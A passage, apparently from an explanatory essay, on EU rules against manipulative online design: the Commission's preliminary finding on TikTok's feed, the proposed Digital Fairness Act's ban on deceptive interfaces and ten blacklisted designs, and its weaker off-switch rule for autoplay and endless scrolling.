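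In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The case is more about which videos the feed selects than about a button or setting. TikTok can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

### The Digital Fairness Act

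The Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. As of December, Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the proposal. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 25 covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already covers. Article 10 would therefore probably apply to a recipe site that sells only its own soup kits, while Article 25 would not.

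The proposal would also ban ten designs in all circumstances. They range from false low-stock claims to pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Free trials could no longer turn into paid plans unless the customer actively accepted. The Premium box would therefore be illegal and the pension box would not, although both enrol people automatically. The proposal separates them by what the default does, and the Premium default starts charging a consumer.

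Existing law often bans such designs already, but regulators have to prove that each one is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this has not protected people well, and welcomes the blacklist for setting clear limits. But a clear limit can also rule out helpful designs. The recipe page's ticked box, "add ingredients to basket", might count as a pre-ticked add-on if the ingredients cost money, even if the site ticked it to help the user eat less fat. The loss would be small, because she could still add the ingredients with one tap. A ban on pre-ticked paid extras is also at least easy to understand and check.

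The Commission chose a weaker rule for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered but rejected having these features off by default for everyone, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. People who answer a consultation are not a random sample of users, so this figure is weak evidence of what most people want.

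Domínguez de Olazábal, whose organisation campaigned for stricter rules, compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made hard to get through. She also worries that a company could use the switch to defend a manipulative feature. Research on defaults supports part of her criticism, because many people keep the setting they start with. How much the switch helps people who would change it will depend on whether they can find it and whether the app remembers their choice, the two points on which Meta lost in Amsterdam.
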